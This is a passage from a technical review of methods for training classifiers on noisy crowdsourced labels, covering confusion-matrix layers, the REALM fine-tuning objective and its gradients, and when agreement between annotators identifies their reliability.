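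The entries of these matrices can be any numbers, since a softmax afterwards turns the results into probabilities. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, used actual confusion matrices instead:

P(annotator j says l | item) = Σₖ Cⱼ(k, l) · p(k | item)

The training loss is the cross-entropy between these predictions and the observed labels. As they point out, it has a serious weakness: infinitely many combinations of network and matrices can fit the labels equally well. Take an annotator who is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, whatever the true answer. Each of these combinations predicts their labels perfectly:

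| Annotator's estimated accuracy | Probability the network gives the true class | Trace of the confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 |

In the last row, the network has learned to reproduce the annotator's errors, so the annotator appears perfect. The *trace* is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which here are the annotator's accuracies on the two classes. Tanno and colleagues add the trace of every annotator's matrix to the loss, multiplied by a small constant. Among solutions that fit equally well, this penalty favours the one that attributes the most error to the annotators, which is the first row. An estimated accuracy below 0.8 would not fit the labels, because even a network certain of the truth could not then predict them correctly.

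The exception is that the penalty alone would favour swapping the labels. If the network always gives the wrong class and the annotator's estimated accuracy is 0.2, the fit is again perfect, and the trace is only 0.4. The theorem of Tanno and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the true and estimated average confusion matrices are both *diagonally dominant*, meaning that each label is more probable on items of its own class than on items of any other. Individual annotators can violate this condition as long as the average satisfies it. To steer training towards such a solution, Tanno and colleagues start every matrix at the identity, which describes a perfect annotator.

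Rodrigues and Pereira also initialise the matrices to the identity. They considered a penalty too, but in the opposite direction, to keep the matrices close to the identity throughout training. They found that initialisation alone worked better, and noted that such a penalty would be wrong for a heavily biased annotator.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Tanno and colleagues simulated four annotators whose labels were right only 45% of the time on average. With one label per photograph, the results were as follows:

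| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, annotators ignored | 36.0 |
| One confusion matrix shared by all annotators | 59.9 |
| One matrix per annotator, no trace penalty | 76.3 |
| One matrix per annotator, with trace penalty | 77.7 |

One shared matrix raises accuracy by about 24 points, and giving each annotator a separate matrix adds another 16. The penalty adds little accuracy, but it reduces the error in the matrices, by about a sixth here and by almost half when every annotator labelled every photograph. Tanno and colleagues attribute the good result without the penalty to an unexplained robustness of deep networks to noise. *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (2023) may offer a better explanation. It proves that the cross-entropy loss alone can recover both the matrices and the true labels, to within a bounded error, given enough labelled items and some further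 conditions.

The penalty also needs tuning. If it outweighs the cross-entropy, the estimated matrices become too diffuse. In Herde and colleagues' benchmark, the trace method ranked poorly with default settings and much better after tuning.

Joint training can lose its advantage when there are very few items. Kumagai and colleagues trained classifiers on a few crowd-labelled photographs of scenes in eight classes. Both versions below started from a network trained on other image tasks.

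| Photographs per class | Majority vote, then training | Crowd layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 59.2% |

With eight photographs in total, an eight-by-eight matrix for each annotator is far more than the data can support.

### The REALM objective

REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, needs only one number per annotator. It applies to fine-tuning, in which a language model that has already learned from a large body of text gets further training on labelled examples. Under its mixture of prediction and guess, the probability of a label is

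P(annotator j says y | item) = wⱼ · P(y | item) + (1 − wⱼ)/K

Here wⱼ is the annotator's mixture weight and P(y | item) is the model's probability for label y. The mixture is equivalent to an output layer with a very restricted confusion matrix, where every off-diagonal entry is (1 − wⱼ)/K and every diagonal entry is wⱼ + (1 − wⱼ)/K.

To get P(y | item), the prompt lists the K classes as lettered options, and the model answers with one letter. A language model normally spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, the pieces of text it can produce. REALM uses only the scores z₁ to z_K that the model gives to the K letters, and applies the softmax to those:

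P(k | item) = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Both parts of the mixture are then distributions over the same K answers. Without the restriction, probability assigned to irrelevant tokens would make every label less likely under the model than under a random guess.

The weight is wⱼ = σ(ωⱼ), where ωⱼ is an unrestricted number that training adjusts along with the model's parameters θ. The loss adds up over all the labels in the training set:

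Loss = −Σ log [ wⱼ · P(y | item) + (1 − wⱼ)/K ]

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy. After training, the model answers new questions without using the fitted weights or any information about the annotators.

REALM has a similar ambiguity but no counterpart to the trace penalty. Its mixture can be rewritten as 1/K + wⱼ(P − 1/K), so the fit to the labels depends only on the product of the annotator's weight, wⱼ, and the difference between the model's prediction, P, and 1/K. Doubling every weight and halving every difference would fit the labels equally well, as long as no weight exceeds 1. The loss therefore doesn't rule out a solution in which the predictions are too close to 1/K and the annotators' weights are too high.

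### How one label changes the model and the weight

The gradients show what training does with each label. Write P for the model's probability of the label that the annotator gave, w for the annotator's weight, and M for the probability under the whole mixture:

M = wP + (1 − w)/K

The loss for this label is −log M. Only P depends on the model's parameters, so the gradient is −(w/M) · ∂P/∂θ. Because ∂P/∂θ equals P · ∂log P/∂θ, we can write it as

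∂Loss/∂θ = −r · ∂log P/∂θ, where r = wP/M = wP / (wP + (1 − w)/K)

The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by r, so it has the same direction but only a fraction r of the size. By Bayes' rule, r is also the probability that the label came from the model's part of the mixture rather than from a guess.

For the annotator's weight, ∂M/∂w = P − 1/K and ∂w/∂ω = w(1 − w), which gives

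∂Loss/∂ω = −w(1 − w)(P − 1/K)/M = −(r − w)

Gradient descent moves ω against the gradient, so an annotator's weight rises whenever the model gives their label a probability above 1/K and falls whenever the probability is below 1/K. If the model is held fixed, the weight settles where it equals the average r over that annotator's labels, unless it reaches 0 or 1.

With four classes, a trusted annotator (w = 0.8) and a distrusted one (w = 0.1) might each give a label that the model finds likely (P = 0.7) or unlikely (P = 0.05):

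| Weight w | Model's probability P | Mixture M | Strength of pull r | Push on ω (r − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.610 | 0.92 | +0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.44 | −0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.295 | 0.24 | +0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

An unlikely label from the distrusted annotator has about 1/46 of its usual influence on the model. This protects the model from memorising errors, because REALM almost ignores the labels that would have the most influence in ordinary training. An unlikely label from the trusted annotator keeps 44% of its influence, but it lowers that annotator's weight somewhat.

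These formulas don't use true labels, so reliability in REALM means agreement with the current model, which matches accuracy only to the extent that the model is right. Suppose the model is confidently wrong on 30% of items. On every item it gives its top answer a probability of 0.94 and each of the other three 0.02. One annotator is always right, and a second always gives the model's top answer. If the model doesn't change, the first annotator's weight settles at 0.65 and the second's rises towards 1, even though the second is right only 70% of the time. On the items the model gets wrong, the first annotator's labels then affect the model with 13% of their usual strength.

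In practice the model also changes during training, and the labels may correct the misconception if most of them contradict it. But the order of events matters, because the weights start to change only once the model favours some answers, either because of its earlier training or because it has begun to learn from the noisy labels. Until then, the model gives every answer a probability of 1/K, so r equals w and no label changes any weight.

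Ghiasvand and colleagues found that the weights ω have to change quickly. They trained ω at a higher learning rate than the model, and varied that rate in simulations where one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, accuracy was 41% at a rate of 0.01 and 66% at 0.5. On OpenBookQA, which has four choices, the same change raised accuracy only from 55% to 58%. They attribute the poor results at low rates to the model learning the noise before the weights can adapt. They selected the rate for the main experiments using a single random seed.

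### Results with real annotators

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four text datasets that include every annotator's individual labels. WikiAttack and WikiToxicity contain comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. WikiAttack labels each comment as a personal attack or not, and WikiToxicity labels each as toxic, neutral or healthy. SentPolarity contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and GoEmotions contains Reddit comments, labelled with one of six emotions or as neutral.

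For each dataset, they measured how often each annotator agreed with the gold labels and kept only those with the lowest and highest agreement: 150 of each for the two Wikipedia datasets, 20 of each for SentPolarity and 10 of each for GoEmotions. They then fine-tuned two sizes of Google's language model Flan-T5, "base" (250 million parameters) and "large" (780 million). Each item has one label in the *sparse* regime and keeps all of its labels in the *shared* regime. Majority vote and Dawid-Skene need several labels per item, so they appear only in the shared regime. "Plain" means ordinary fine-tuning on the individual labels, without regard to who gave them.

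These are the test accuracies for the base model, in percent:

| Dataset | Sparse: REALM | Sparse: plain | Shared: REALM | Shared: plain | Shared: majority vote | Shared: Dawid-Skene | Trained on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 92.4 | 84.7 | 93.5 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| WikiToxicity | 67.8 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 74.4 |
| SentPolarity | 87.0 | 84.2 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 90.8 |
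| GoEmotions | 62.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 70.2 |

REALM had the highest accuracy on the first three datasets in both regimes. This was also true with the large model. Across these 12 comparisons, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. Its average lead was 4.2 points in the sparse regime, where the only alternative ignores annotators' identities, and 1.6 points in the shared regime, where Dawid-Skene can also use them.

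Even those 1.6 points may not be due to joint training alone. The Dawid-Skene pipeline picked the most probable label for each item and trained on it as if it were certain. Plain fine-tuning in the shared regime keeps all the conflicting labels, which amounts to training on the share of votes for each class. On WikiToxicity, plain fine-tuning beat majority vote by 4.2 points and also beat Dawid-Skene, so reducing the votes to a single hard label seems to have hurt performance there. The two-stage pipeline of Raykar and colleagues used soft labels and still did worse than joint training, but a soft version of Dawid-Skene would have been a fairer comparison for REALM.

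Choosing the annotators by their agreement with gold labels almost certainly makes the gains larger than they would be for an ordinary crowd. The WikiAttack pool contains 300 of the dataset's 4,048 workers, drawn only from the two extremes of agreement, and half of them agree with the gold labels barely more often than chance. Such a pool strongly favors a method that separates good annotators from bad ones over methods that treat everyone alike. REALM doesn't use the gold labels in training, but a project without them could not select such a pool. The results therefore show that REALM can exploit a wide spread of reliability, but not how much it would gain with the full crowd.

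The results on GoEmotions support this reading. Its 82 raters were trained and of similar quality, and even the ten best and ten worst differed little. REALM's results were between 0.4 points better and 0.2 points worse than the best alternative, which is within the variation between random seeds. With the base model, every method, including REALM, scored at least 7.7 points below training on gold labels.

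### Results with simulated errors

REALM assumes that wrong labels are uniform random guesses, but real annotators make more patterned mistakes. To test how much this matters, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators on five question-answering datasets, with one label per question. They used three sets of accuracies and three rules for choosing a wrong answer:

- **Uniform:** every wrong answer is equally likely, as REALM assumes.
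- **Asymmetric:** the option after the correct one gets four times the weight of each other wrong option. With four options, this is two thirds of the errors. (The paper's appendix gives 57%, which is the figure for five options.)
- **Systematic:** each annotator always makes the same kind of mistake, picking the option a fixed number of places after the correct one.

The 135 comparisons between REALM and plain fine-tuning covered five datasets and three sizes of Flan-T5, the smallest with 80 million parameters. REALM had the higher average accuracy in 125 of them. Over five random seeds, the difference was statistically significant in 99 comparisons that favoured REALM and four that favoured plain fine-tuning.

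The gains looked much smaller under systematic errors. When one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%, the average gain for the large model was 17.3 points with uniform errors, 19.4 with asymmetric ones and 4.8 with systematic ones. Ghiasvand and colleagues propose that such regular errors partly hide how unreliable an annotator is, but the details of the simulation suggest another explanation.

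According to their appendix, annotator i makes a mistake by giving the answer (t + i + 1) mod K, where t is the number of the correct answer and "mod K" means that counting starts again from 0 after K − 1. If the annotators are numbered 0, 1 and 2, their answers are one, two and three places after the correct one. That works with four or five options. With two options, moving two places leads back to where it started, so annotator 1's "mistakes" are correct answers. With three options, the same happens to annotator 2. The rule as printed would therefore produce annotators with these accuracies:

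| Intended accuracies | Actual, K = 2 | Actual, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 1 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 1 |

With two options, the three settings are identical. The results on PIQA, the only dataset with two options, are consistent with this. Under systematic errors, in all three settings, the base model scored 66.92% with REALM and 64.87% with plain fine-tuning, and the large model scored 77.67% and 75.60%. The standard deviations also match across settings. Under uniform errors, by contrast, REALM's lead for the large model ranged from 2.6 to 50.2 points. Numbering the annotators from 1 would also cause some wrap-round, but the three settings would still differ.

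This is an inference from the printed rule and the published results, and Ghiasvand and colleagues do not mention it. It would also explain why REALM lost to plain fine-tuning seven times on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with three options, always under systematic errors. Ghiasvand and colleagues blame the small training set of 450 questions, but REALM won every comparison on the same dataset under the other two rules. If the third annotator was always right, 93% of the labels in the second setting were correct, and REALM had little noise to remove. Plain fine-tuning of the base model scored 60.6% in that setting, close to the 61.0% from training on the true labels, while REALM scored 56.6%.

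A fair test of robustness should therefore use only ARC, OpenBookQA and RiddleSense, the three datasets with at least four options. PIQA is also unsuitable for the asymmetric rule, because its two-option questions have only one possible wrong answer. The table gives REALM's average gain over plain fine-tuning across the three model sizes, in percentage points.

| Accuracies | Datasets | Uniform | Asymmetric | Systematic |
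|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | All five | 11.5 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | Four or more options | 6.9 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | All five | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Four or more options | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | All five | 5.8 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | Four or more options | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

On these three datasets the type of error makes little difference. The gradients suggest this is because an annotator loses weight whenever the model gives their label a probability below 1/K, whichever wrong answer they chose. The systematic rule was also fairly mild in one respect, because no two annotators made the same mistake. Even with accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the correct answer made up 37% of the labels on a four-option dataset, and the two most common wrong answers made up 30% each. Annotators who all made the same mistake would be a harder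 test.

Leaving out the two datasets with fewer than four options also weakens the paper's finding that REALM's gains grow with model size. With annotator accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and uniform errors, the average gain over all five datasets rose from 6.7 points for the small model to 10.5 for the base model and 17.3 for the large one. On the datasets with four or more options, it rose only from 5.8 to 7.3 and 7.4. Much of the original trend came from PIQA, where most labels were wrong in this setting and plain fine-tuning taught the large model to prefer the wrong answers. In the sparse regime of the experiments with real annotators, the average gain on the first three datasets was smaller for the large model (3.6 points) than for the base model (4.9), although the large model also trained for fewer steps.

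The comparison with two-stage training depends on the annotators too. Ghiasvand and colleagues ran further simulations with uniform errors in which all three annotators labelled every question. When two of them were right only 10% of the time, Dawid-Skene failed badly, scoring 19% on OpenBookQA against 57% for REALM. But when the three were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, Dawid-Skene was ahead on four of the five datasets after 200 training steps, the budget in the main simulations. After 2,000 steps, REALM was ahead on four. By then, the models trained on Dawid-Skene labels had mostly got worse or stopped improving. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute this to the models memorising the errors left in those labels.

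These are the highest accuracies that each method reached at 200, 1,000 or 2,000 steps, in percent:

| Dataset | Options | REALM | Dawid-Skene, then training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 46.8 | 46.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 59.1 | 60.6 |
| PIQA | 2 | 67.8 | 51.9 |

The two methods score within 1.5 points of each other on every dataset except PIQA. Picking the best stopping point this way requires true labels, but Herde and colleagues found that noisy labels alone worked nearly as well as true ones for choosing training settings, including the number of passes through the data. With several labels per item and a reasonable mix of annotators, a two-stage pipeline that stops training in time may lose very little performance.

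## When agreement between annotators determines their reliability

REALM and the networks with one confusion matrix per annotator can both explain the same labels in more than one way, and more labels of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, so whether more labelling can solve a problem depends on identifiability.

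With unlimited items, we would know exactly how often each combination of labels occurs, such as annotators A and B saying toxic while C says fine. Whether those frequencies determine the annotators' reliabilities still depends on the model. Ahn points out that Dawid-Skene is the wrong model when items vary continuously in quality instead of falling into true classes. Fitting it to unlimited data then gives the parameter values that maximise the likelihood, which may not be the ones that score items most accurately. The results below assume the model is right.

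### Counting equations and unknowns

Two annotators who answer the same yes-or-no questions can produce four combinations of answers. The four frequencies add up to 1, so three of them are free. Dawid-Skene has five unknowns here: the share of items whose true answer is yes, and two error rates for each annotator. Three free frequencies cannot determine all five. With a third annotator, there are seven free frequencies and seven unknowns.

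In general, N annotators and K classes give Kᴺ − 1 free frequencies. The unknowns are K − 1 class frequencies and, for each annotator, K(K − 1) confusion-matrix entries, for a total of N·K(K − 1) + K − 1.

| Annotators | Classes | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 27 |
| 3 | 4 | 63 | 39 |

With two annotators, the shortfall is always K(K − 1), the number of free parameters in one confusion matrix. If we knew one annotator's matrix and it was invertible, we could work out the other's. Without such knowledge, two annotators are not enough to determine the matrices. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* applies Dawid-Skene to just two language models, using 400 human-labelled gold items to set the starting values and a prior that favours correct answers. Because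 many solutions fit the labels equally well, the starting values and the prior largely determine which one EM returns.

Enough equations are necessary for a unique solution but don't guarantee one. The equation x² = 4 has one unknown but two solutions. Equations can also be redundant. Suppose the third annotator answers at random. The frequency of any combination of three answers is then the frequency of the first two answers multiplied by the rate at which the third annotator gives the third answer. Four numbers therefore determine all seven frequencies, and the first two annotators are no easier to assess than without the third.

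### Three annotators and a yes-or-no question

In the simplest case, the two classes are equally common and each annotator is equally accurate on both. Code the answers as +1 and −1, and the true label Y in the same way. If an annotator has accuracy a, their answer times Y is +1 with probability a and −1 otherwise, so its expected value is

c = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

This c is the mixture weight from earlier, for two classes, so it is 0 at chance.

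We can't observe Y, but we can multiply two annotators' answers together. Because Y² = 1, the product X₁X₂ equals (X₁Y)(X₂Y). If the two annotators err independently, its expected value r₁₂ is therefore c₁c₂. Three annotators give three such equations:

r₁₂ = c₁c₂,  r₁₃ = c₁c₃,  r₂₃ = c₂c₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only c₁:

c₁² = r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃

Each r is twice the rate at which the two annotators agree, minus 1, so it can be computed directly from the labels. The derivation relies on symmetric errors, but not on equal class frequencies. If the annotators' errors are correlated, r₁₂ no longer equals c₁c₂ and the formula gives wrong accuracies.

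Take annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so that c is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. With unlimited items we would observe these agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 56% | 0.12 |

The formula gives c₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8 and the first annotator's accuracy is 0.9. Similarly, c₂² = 0.36 and c₃² = 0.04, which give accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6. The 74% agreement between the first two annotators would not determine their accuracies by itself, because it also fits accuracies of 1 and 0.74, or 0.85 for both.

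The formula gives only the square of c, so the sign is undetermined. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The signs can only flip together, because each r shows whether two annotators' c values have the same sign.

The formula also fails if one of the other annotators guesses at random. If the third annotator does, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are both 0, and c₁² is 0 divided by 0. An annotator only slightly better than chance causes nearly the same problem. If the third annotator's accuracy were 0.52, r₁₃ would be 0.032 and r₂₃ would be 0.024. Estimated from 1,000 items, each has a standard error of about 0.03, so the estimate of c₁² can easily be negative or far above 1.

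Even in the example with the 0.6 annotator, learning accuracy from agreement takes many items. After 1,000 items, the estimate of the first annotator's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with about 0.01 if the same items had gold labels.

### Unequal classes and unequal errors

Real annotators often recognise one class better than the other. The general method for yes-or-no questions comes from Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*. They use an annotator's *balanced accuracy* π, the average of their accuracies on the two classes, and the class imbalance b, which is the share of true yes items minus the share of true no items. The covariance between two annotators' answers is then

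(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

This has the same product form as before, with an extra unknown factor of 1 − b². If b is known, as it may be for a disease whose prevalence doctors have measured, the covariances and how often each annotator says yes determine both of each annotator's error rates, up to a choice of sign.

If b is unknown, pairs of annotators leave it open. Here are two sets of annotators that pairwise data cannot tell apart:

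| | Half of comments toxic | 60% of comments toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: accuracy on toxic, on fine | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.83, 0.99 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.87 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.62 |
| All three say toxic | 22.0% | 21.5% |

In both columns, every annotator says "toxic" half the time, and every pair agrees equally often. Adding annotators does not solve this, because each one adds two unknowns but only two independent numbers to the pairwise data, so the data are always one equation short.

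The missing equation comes from looking at three annotators at once, as in the last row. Jaffe and colleagues show that the three-way covariance is

−2b(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(2πₖ − 1)

Comparing the three-way covariance with the pairwise covariances gives b. Three annotators supply three rates of saying yes, three pairwise covariances and one three-way covariance, which accounts for the earlier count of seven. But the three-way signal is weak. In the example, about 2,000 items would be needed for the difference between the columns to reach two standard errors.

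To guarantee that their estimates converge to the true values, Jaffe and colleagues assume that at least three annotators have a balanced accuracy different from chance and that errors are independent within every group of three annotators. They also propose trying many values of b and keeping the one that makes the labels most likely. This method was more accurate on simulated data, but it requires all the annotators' errors to be jointly independent.

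### Label swapping

The undetermined sign is the two-class case of *label swapping*. Nothing in a table of labels links the model's hidden class 1 to the word "toxic". If we rename the hidden classes and rearrange every annotator's confusion matrix to match, each combination of labels keeps the same probability. Three-way data do not determine the sign either, because swapping the two class names reverses the sign of b and of every c. K classes can be named in K! ways (24 for four classes), and choosing among them requires an assumption or some gold items.

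Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the annotators have a balanced accuracy above 0.5. Tanno and colleagues' theorem instead requires the average confusion matrix to be diagonally dominant. These assumptions can favour different solutions, even though they sound similar.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time on four-option questions and two others are each right 10% of the time, with wrong answers spread evenly. The correct answer makes up 37% of all labels and each wrong one 21%, so the average matrix is diagonally dominant under the true names. If the options are renamed so that none keeps its original name, the good annotator appears to be right 3% of the time and the two bad ones 30% each, which is above the 25% expected from guessing. Assuming that most annotators beat chance would therefore lead to a false solution.

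### An unreliable majority

This is the pool on which Dawid-Skene failed badly in the simulations of Ghiasvand and colleagues, where all three annotators labelled every question. These are the base model's test accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset | Options | Guessing | Majority vote, then training | Dawid-Skene, then training | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 25 | 40.9 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
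| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 20 | 33.2 | 19.8 | 39.4 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 33 | 28.5 | 18.6 | 60.8 |
| PIQA | 2 | 50 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 64.8 |

OpenBookQA has 63 free frequencies, well above its 39 unknowns, yet the model trained on Dawid-Skene labels scored 19.4%, below chance. Random labels would have left it near 25%, so the Dawid-Skene labels must have steered it away from correct answers.

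Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the unreliable majority biases the estimated confusion matrices towards a wrong consensus. The agreement rates support this, since on a four-option question the two bad annotators agree with each other 28% of the time, while the good one agrees with each of them only 12% of the time.

EM commonly starts from the majority vote, which is a bad starting point here. With ties broken at random, the good annotator matches the vote on 39% of questions and each bad one on 55%. The first M-step therefore estimates that the two bad annotators are more reliable than the good one, and the next E-step gives their answers more weight. Starting with more weight on the good annotator would lead towards the true solution. We can't use the likelihood to choose between the two resulting solutions, because the true solution and its renamed versions fit equally well.

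PIQA is the clearest case of swapping. With two options, the mirror image of the true solution has one annotator who is right 10% of the time and two who are right 90% of the time. If Dawid-Skene settled on that solution, its labels would be wrong on about 97% of the questions. A model trained on them should learn to choose the wrong option, so reversing its answers should make it a good model. The model in the table scored 35.1%, so its reversed answers would score 64.9%, almost exactly REALM's score.

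REALM is not immune to the same problem. Its weights can't be negative, so for each set of predictions we can work out the best weights and the resulting loss per label:

| | Model always right | Model follows the swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 1.07 | 1.38 |
| Two options | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The loss favours the correct answers when there are four options, but with two it favours a model that is always wrong, because that model explains two annotators' labels instead of one's. REALM's 64.8% accuracy on PIQA therefore probably depends on starting with a pretrained language model that already leans towards the right answers, and on weights that adapt quickly enough to use this. A larger majority of bad annotators can overwhelm that advantage. When Ghiasvand and colleagues gave each question a single label and raised the number of bad annotators from two to nine, REALM's accuracy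 on PIQA fell from 65% to 44%. They attribute this to weak identifiability with two classes.

### Theorems for more than two classes

One way to handle K classes is to ask yes-or-no questions, such as "is it class 3 or not?" Jaffe and colleagues prove that this recovers the class frequencies and the diagonal of every confusion matrix. But even if we consider every way of dividing the classes into two sets, the averages and pairwise covariances do not in general determine how often each annotator gives each wrong answer.

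Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, recover the full matrices from three-way data. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the annotators into three groups and average the labels within each group, so that each group acts like one annotator.
2. Use the three-way frequencies to find the groups' average confusion matrices. A table of pairs can be factored in many ways, but the three-way table can be factored in only one, up to the order of the classes.
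3. Name the classes by assuming that, within each group, the correct label is on average more likely than any particular wrong one.
4. Compare each annotator with another group to get their individual matrix, then use the results to start EM.

Every class and every annotator must appear in the data with positive probability, and each group's average matrix must be invertible. Individual annotators may be poor as long as their group is good enough. But with only three annotators, each group has one member, so a pool with accuracies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 breaks the assumption in step 3. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the assumptions hold, a single round of EM from this starting point gives the best possible rate of convergence, up to a logarithmic factor.

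Three-way frequencies need a lot of data. If each annotator labels a random fifth of 10,000 items, two annotators share about 400 and three share about 80. (Grouping helps, because an item then needs a label from any member of each group.) Ibrahim and colleagues therefore use only pairs. For annotators m and l, let R be the table of how often each pair of answers occurs. With the columns of each confusion matrix A standing for the true classes, and D holding the class frequencies on its diagonal,

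R = Aₘ D Aₗᵀ

This is consistent with the finding that pairwise data always give one equation too few, because the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 adds information. In the toxic-comment example, the pairwise data allow any share of toxic comments from 39% to 61%. Outside that range, annotator 1 would need an accuracy above 1 on one of the classes. If annotator 1 had been perfect on both classes, the range would have shrunk to a single value.

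The theorem for their faster algorithm requires a *class specialist* for each class, an annotator who almost never gives that label to items of other classes. Different annotators can be specialists for different classes, so no annotator has to be perfect. Each annotator must share enough items with specialists for all the classes, and every confusion matrix must be invertible, which rules out anyone who never uses one of the labels. The algorithm can then recover the matrices to within a bounded error, but not the order of the classes.

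A second theorem relaxes the specialist condition but requires more overlap between annotators. There must be two separate groups of annotators whose skills are varied enough, and every member of one group must share items with every member of the other. Anyone outside the groups must share items with at least one member. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest assigning work so that every pair of annotators labels some items in common. Then, if one annotator is well trained, everyone else's labels can be compared with that person's, even if nobody knows who it is.

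They also tested whether a better starting point helps EM. They trained several classifiers to act as annotators, and each labelled a random half of the items. The table shows the percentage of items that each method got wrong.

| Dataset | Majority vote | EM started from majority vote | EM started from the pairwise method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 4.8 | 66.5 | 4.4 |
| Mushroom | 0.6 | 48.0 | 0.2 |
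| Adult | 16.2 | 75.2 | 16.3 |

The middle column is weaker evidence against starting from majority vote than it looks, because that start was over 99% correct on Mushroom. About 48% of the mushrooms in that dataset are poisonous, so calling them all edible would produce the 48% error rate. The fitted model may have put nearly every item in one class, perhaps because of how the code handled missing labels. On five datasets labelled by people, the two starting points gave error rates within one percentage point of each other.

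### Pairs of annotators with no items in common

In large projects, most pairs of annotators never label the same item. Ibrahim and Fu (2021), in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, found no shared items for 91% of pairs in RTE, which has 164 annotators, and 97% in TREC, which has 762. They estimate the missing tables of label co-occurrences from the tables that link those annotators through others.

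For yes-or-no questions with symmetric errors, the idea reduces to one line. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 share no items, but 1 shares some with 3, 2 shares some with 4, and 3 and 4 share some with each other. Then

r₁₂ = r₁₃ · r₂₄ / r₃₄

because c₃ and c₄ cancel. If c is 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 for the four annotators, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.08 / 0.24 = 0.16, which is indeed 0.8 × 0.2. The go-betweens must not be at chance, or the division fails. The same trick can compare an annotator with themselves, which gives c₁² = r₁₃ · r₁₄ / r₃₄. This is the three-annotator formula again.

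Once all the tables are available, including each annotator's table with themselves, one set of specialists across the whole crowd is enough. The 2019 theorem needed, roughly, a full set in each of two separate groups. However, errors in the observed tables carry over to the imputed ones. Imputation also requires chains of overlap between annotators, and in TREC, using intermediate annotators reduced the share of missing tables only from 97% to 92%.

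On RTE, the method got 48.8% of items wrong without imputation and 13.9% with the go-between formula. A more robust version, which fits all the observed tables together and gives less weight to those that fit badly, got 7.3% wrong. Ordinary EM started from majority vote did equally well, so the stronger theory did not improve accuracy on this dataset. However, Ibrahim and Fu show that the guarantee can hold when most pairs are missing.

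### Adding a classifier

Everything so far uses only the table of labels, but joint training also uses the content of the items. *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* sets out when this identifies both the classifier and the confusion matrices. For an item x, the model predicts an annotator's label probabilities as A·f(x), where A is the annotator's confusion matrix and f(x) is the classifier's prediction. For any invertible matrix Q, AQ and Q⁻¹f(x) have the same product, so the theorem has to rule out any alternative pair that still contains valid probabilities.

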